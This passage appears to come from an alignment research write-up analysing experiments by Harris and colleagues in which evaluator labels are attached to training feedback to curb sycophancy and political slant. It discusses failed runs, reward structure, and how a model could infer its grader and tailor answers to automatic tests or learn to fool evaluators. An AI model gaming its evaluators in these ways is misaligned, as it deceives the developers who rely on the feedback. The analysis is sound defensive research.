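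The original Llama model (last column), given the same request to be unbiased, was even-handed 82.0% of the time. Training on slanted answers lowered that by 32 points, and adding the labels reduced the drop by 15 points (first row). A developer who can choose whether to do this training would do better to skip it. The labels would be worth having if the slanted data also taught a useful skill, but the experiment didn't include one.

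Another, simpler explanation for the 15 points is that the labels may have tied the slant to the four profiles, so that less of it spread to other prompts, much as happens with an inoculation prompt. The model would then be reverting to its earlier even-handedness, without inferring what an unbiased evaluator would want. Testing the model trained with labels on prompts that have none would help distinguish the two explanations.

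### Why three of nine runs failed

The 21.6% is an average over nine runs. Six became sensitive to the label, and three kept agreeing with the user as the original model had. If those three stayed near 47%, the other six averaged about 9%. With only nine runs, the true share of runs that fail to become sensitive to the label could be anywhere from about 7% to 70%.

The reward gives a likely reason. Write s for the evaluator's suggestibility, which varied evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 in training.

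| User's answer | Reward for "correct" | Reward for "incorrect" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 1 or s, whichever is larger | 0 |
| Wrong | s | 1 |

When the user is wrong, honesty scores higher if s is below 1, and agreement scores higher if s is above 1. Because the average of s is exactly 1, a model that ignores the label averages 1.0625 points per problem whether it always agrees or always tells the truth. The best possible use of the label averages 1.125, which is only about 6% more. The original model already agreed with almost every wrong answer, so it had few honest answers to learn from. Even with a bonus for varied outputs, three runs continued to agree with almost every wrong answer.

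### Ignoring a label and failing to extrapolate

A bad result at an unseen label has at least two possible causes, and a sweep through the labels can separate them.

| Response to labels from training | Response to the unseen label | Diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flat | The same as to the others | Neglect |
| Correct | Wrong or erratic | Failure to extrapolate |
| Correct | Correct | The label works, at least on this test |

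The three failed runs belong in the first row. A return-conditioned model that matches its targets within the data, but behaves erratically when asked for twice the highest return in the data, belongs in the second. Contrasting pairs or a stronger reward for reading the label can help with neglect but do little for extrapolation, which needs a wider range of labels or a label whose meaning the model can work out. This favors labels in plain language, because the model already knew the word "unbiased" before this training, whereas it can learn what a new "good" tag means only from what the tagged examples have in common.

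The extrapolation in the six successful runs was fairly easy. Labels from 33% to 67% correspond to values of s below 1, so training had already rewarded honesty under those labels, and the model only had to stay honest at 0%. "UNBIASED" is also a new label, but it sits between the moderate progressive and moderate conservative profiles. The method's intended use is harder because the model must give answers that would satisfy an evaluator who notices mistakes that no evaluator in training could catch.

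Choosing when to stop training is also difficult. Harris and colleagues picked checkpoints by testing at a suggestibility of 17%, inside the range they had held out. They could do this because anyone can check a one-digit sum. A developer who wants better oversight than currently exists has no such test. The closest substitute is to withhold the strictest evaluator available, train on the weaker ones, and check whether the model, when given the withheld evaluator's name, produces answers that evaluator approves.

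### When the model can guess who is judging

The label may also lose its value because the model can infer the evaluator from the task. In the addition experiment, the evaluator's suggestibility was set at random, so nothing in the problem revealed it. But if, in real training, automatic tests grade 98% of programming answers and people grade the rest, the evaluator's label adds at most 0.14 bits of information on those tasks. A capable model could learn to tailor its answers to the tests whenever it sees a programming problem, and keep doing so when the label names a careful human expert. The best protection is to have different evaluators judge the same kinds of task. This applies the idea of contrasting pairs to evaluators, but it costs more.

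A model might also read the label but not believe it. Every label in training referred to a real evaluator, but the label at deployment describes an ideal one that doesn't exist. A model with knowledge of how developers train and test models might find that description implausible and assume that one of the usual evaluators will judge its answer. Harris and colleagues reply that a model is often uncertain about how its answer will be judged, so even a hypothetical label should carry some weight, though they are unsure about this. Their experiments don't settle the question because the evaluator in them, a strict grader of sums, is easy to believe in.

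A developer could directly test whether a model uses the label by making it conflict with the other cues. They could take tasks that automatic tests usually grade, have people grade some of them, truthfully label those examples as human-graded, and check whether the model's answers to them suit human graders or automatic tests.

The labels may also be inaccurate. Harris and colleagues answer that describing flawed feedback is easier than giving flawless feedback, which seems right for known flaws. But if a developer doesn't know that an evaluator can be fooled in some way, the label won't mention that flaw, and the model may then learn that fooling the evaluator is part of what a good evaluator wants.
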